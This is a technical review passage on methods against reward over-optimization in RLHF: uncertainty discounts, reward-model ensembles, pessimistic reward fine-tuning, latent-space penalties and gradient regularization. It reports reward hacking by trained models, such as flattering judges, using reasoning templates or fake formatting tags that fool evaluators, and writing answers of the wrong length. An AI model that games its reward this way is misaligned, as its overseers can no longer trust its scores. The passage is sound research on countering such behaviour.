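KL penalties, chi-squared penalties and supervised losses all keep a model close to existing responses, but distance from the reference model is only a rough guide to how wrong the judge is. For example, a judge can overrate an ordinary compliment even if it scores an unusual proof correctly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related objection that a KL limit shrinks the region in which the model searches, but the model still maximizes the same flawed score there. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training can even increase exploitation of the reward once online training begins.

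Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead penalize signs that the judge may be wrong, such as disagreement among reward models or a sharp change in score after a tiny change to the response.

### Discounting uncertain scores

Suppose a reward model scores one response at 1.1 and another at 1.0, but is much less certain about the first. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that the second response is the more reasonable choice in a case like this. Ordinary RLHF and DPO favor the first because they treat the estimated reward as exact.

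Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a discount for uncertainty. They replace the single score with a distribution of plausible scores, and imagine an adversary who shifts that distribution toward low values but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst case the adversary can produce is

effective reward = −β·log(average of exp(−r/β)),

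where the average is over the plausible scores r. If these are normally distributed, the effective reward is the mean minus variance/(2β). With standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1 and β = 0.5, the two responses above get effective rewards of 0.85 and 0.99, so the second one wins.

In practice the plausible scores may come from an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained reward models. The formula then includes two older rules as limits. It gives the ensemble's average score when β is very large and its lowest score when β is close to zero. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it 0:

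| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.96 |

At β = 0.1, the simpler formula gives a value below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the formula as a default for small ensembles, because they contain too little information about the distribution's shape. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

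The paper is purely theoretical and keeps the KL penalty. It uses the same β for the penalty and the adversary, which is a stated simplification. It also assumes that the judge's uncertainty should lower the reward, since its Bayesian derivation without an adversary gives the opposite sign and raises the reward of uncertain responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) tests a discount based on ensemble disagreement and variation among annotators, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents. Its tests used simulated decision and control tasks, so they are weak evidence about language models.

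### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already found a limit to ensembles. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. For each task and size, the 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

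Pairwise labels don't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores, so the lowest or median score across the ensemble would have meant little. The researchers therefore added a term that pulls the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero.

Ensembles of five worked better than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained with different seeds. But the trained models still exploited errors that all the members shared. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for factual consistency wrote ones that were too short. The assistant trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

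*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyzes why averaging reward models from different training runs helps. An average removes only errors that differ between the runs, however. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the formula for J judges whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

variance of the average error = σ²·[1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J].

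If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges' scores reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.6σ², and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5σ². If σ is 1 and the errors are normally distributed, the score of the top-rated response out of 64 overstates its quality by at most 2.9 points on average with one judge, 2.2 with five and 2.0 with an unlimited number.

Disagreement among the judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If all ten reward models in the earlier example added half a point for a compliment, their disagreement wouldn't change, so the effective reward after the discount would rise by the full half point.

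Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all the judges share. Ten judges that overrate compliments by half a point give the same scores as ten accurate judges would if compliments were worth half a point. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact checker, or additional assumptions about the judges. If the outside measure is noisy, its noise enters every judge's estimated error and looks like a shared bias. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose comparing the judges with two outside measures whose errors are independent.

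*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that, in training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the reward rose more smoothly with several evaluator models than with one. Late in training, though, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had found reasoning templates that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the solutions were wrong.

### Fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic

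Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself cautious before using it to train a language model. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

1. Select a response by best-of-n sampling with the current reward model.
2. Lower that response's score relative to a response from the reference model, while keeping the loss on the preference labels low.

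In symbols, PET looks for the reward r that minimizes

(average r over the selected responses) − (average r over the reference model's responses) + w·L(r),

where L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the labels and w is its weight. A high score survives if lowering it would make the reward model contradict many labels, and falls if few labels support it. Liu and colleagues derived the supervised anchor from a similar problem, but PET leaves out the KL term and uses best-of-n sampling in place of a trained policy.

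Xu and colleagues then used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries. The table shows how often Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct preferred the Pythia model's summaries to human ones, with the KL divergence in parentheses.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

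Training with the ordinary reward model fails without the KL penalty, but the penalty makes the result worse with the pessimistic reward model. A model with a large divergence can therefore still write good summaries, and a KL penalty would have ruled out the best model in the table. That model is only 0.6 points ahead of ordinary PPO with a penalty, however, and the table has just one penalized run for each reward model, so tuning the coefficient for either might change the result.

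PET had a clearer lead on movie reviews, where the goal was positive sentiment. It scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty. As in the original DPO experiment, the same model supplied the labels and measured sentiment, so there was no judge bias to exploit. The researchers used only about a quarter as much data as that experiment, so the result is evidence that PET handles errors from scarce data, but it doesn't show that PET handles a biased judge.

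Theory doesn't explain the good result at a divergence of 114. Xu and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee as Liu and colleagues without the KL term, but only for best-of-n sampling. With n = 64, as in the main experiments, best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from the model that supplies the samples. PPO moved much further from its starting model, to responses that PET was unlikely to have sampled and corrected.

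PET can reduce the bonus for a compliment only by fitting the labels less well. If a useful drug warning appeared as often as the compliment and had the same support in the labels, PET would reduce its bonus by the same amount. In the theorem, w grows with the square root of the number of labels, so a larger biased dataset leaves PET less room to depart from the judge's preferences.

### A penalty in the reward model's latent space

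A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called a *latent representation*, before calculating a score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train this representation as an *information bottleneck*, which keeps information that predicts the preference labels and discards as much of the rest as possible.

They then compare the trained model's responses with those of the supervised fine-tuned model in this latent space. For a response with representation s, the penalty is γ times the Mahalanobis distance,

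distance = √((s − m)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(s − m)),

where m is the average representation of the supervised model's responses and Σ is their covariance matrix. This measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations. A shift of 0.5 counts as half a standard deviation in a direction where responses normally vary by 1, but as five in a direction where they vary by 0.1.

A response with an ordinary representation therefore receives little penalty, even if its wording was improbable under the reference model. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers in this representation space. The researchers also track the share of outliers during training to tell when to stop.

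The fairest comparison with KL uses the same information-bottleneck reward model for both penalties. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers on Anthropic's dialogue prompts. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model trained | Helpfulness prompts: latent penalty | Helpfulness prompts: KL | Harmlessness prompts: latent penalty | Harmlessness prompts: KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
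| Llama2-7B | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4% | 16.8% | 32.0% | 26.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2% | 17.0% | 31.6% | 27.5% |

The latent penalty has a large lead on helpfulness and a small one on harmlessness. The new reward model didn't always remove the need for a penalty. On the harmlessness prompts, two of the four models trained with it and no penalty lost more often than they won against models trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

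Miao and colleagues had no gold score, so they used GPT-4 both to compare answers and to check them for known patterns of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. If GPT-4 and the reward model are both biased toward some feature, that feature could improve the win rate without counting as reward hacking.

A bottleneck that keeps whatever predicts the labels will also keep a consistent bias in them, such as annotators' preference for compliments. The distance penalty doesn't reliably remove such a bias either because, like the chi-squared penalty, it restrains rare features far more than common ones. Suppose one latent direction records only whether a response contains a compliment, as 20% of the supervised model's responses do. Along that direction, responses with a compliment are 2 standard deviations from the mean and the others are 0.5. If only 0.1% of responses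 contained a compliment, those responses would be about 32 standard deviations from the mean.

Unlike a KL penalty, the latent penalty also does not penalize lost variety. It depends on each response separately, so it stays very small when a model repeats a single typical answer to a prompt.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a different sign of error, a large gap between the judge's scores for two nearly identical responses. Such responses should be similar in quality, so the gap suggests that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. Suppose 10% of the model's response pairs are nearly identical, with gold rewards that differ by at most 0.1 but judge scores that differ by more than 3. By the paper's bound, the judge's Bradley–Terry loss is then at least 0.037 above the lowest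 possible value.

Training can avoid these sharp peaks by subtracting γ times the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective. This favors weights where a small change barely affects the average reward. The program computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference to correct the update. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses. The theory connecting flat regions to accurate rewards assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete, so the case for language models depends on experiments.

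The same idea may explain why reference resets raised the true reward more than lowering β in stages did, even though the two methods were matched to have the same theoretical optimum. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and then shrank, and the reward model's error on the current responses shrank with it. On Reddit summaries, adding resets to GRPO raised the win rate from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

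The researchers then compared the explicit gradient penalty with the alternatives on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models' win rates against reference answers.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
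| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helps at every model size, and the gradient penalty helps more. The researchers tried five KL coefficients and three gradient penalty strengths for the two smaller models, and two coefficients and one strength for the largest, so tuning doesn't obviously favor the gradient penalty. But they added the KL penalty to the loss. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics experiments, putting K3 in the loss worked less well than putting K1 in the reward, so these runs may not show the KL penalty at its best.

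The gradient penalty's advantage over KL at 1.5 billion parameters is small compared with the variation between runs. When the researchers repeated the whole process three times, including training the reward model, the gradient penalty beat KL by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points, while the KL results ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. Resets beat the gradient penalty once, by 42.4% to 40.2%, in the run with the most accurate reward model.

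GPT-4.1-nano both labeled the training pairs and judged the final answers, so these win rates measure how well each method avoids the reward model's mistakes in imitating GPT-4.1-nano. If GPT-4.1-nano is itself biased, answers that appeal to its bias win more often.

A test on GSM8K avoided this problem by using an answer checker as the gold measure. During training, the judge was a small language model that was given the correct solution. Without a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to mislead this judge, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty, though the researchers hadn't tuned either penalty's strength for this task. The unpenalized models added extra brackets and made-up formatting tags, which a penalty on sharp peaks should discourage.

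A steady preference for flattery is different, because the judge's bonus may hardly depend on how the compliment is worded. The researchers warn that their method could favor a region where the reward is flat but wrong. They know of no reward with this property, but the compliment example has it. If a single weight controls the log-odds of a compliment, and μ is the share of responses with one, the gradient of the half-point bonus is 0.5·μ·(1 − μ). That is 0.08 when 20% of responses contain a compliment and 0.015 when 97% do. The gradient penalty is therefore smaller for the model that nearly always flatters, and a developer who monitored the gradient for signs of exploitation would see it shrink as the share of responses with compliments neared 100%.
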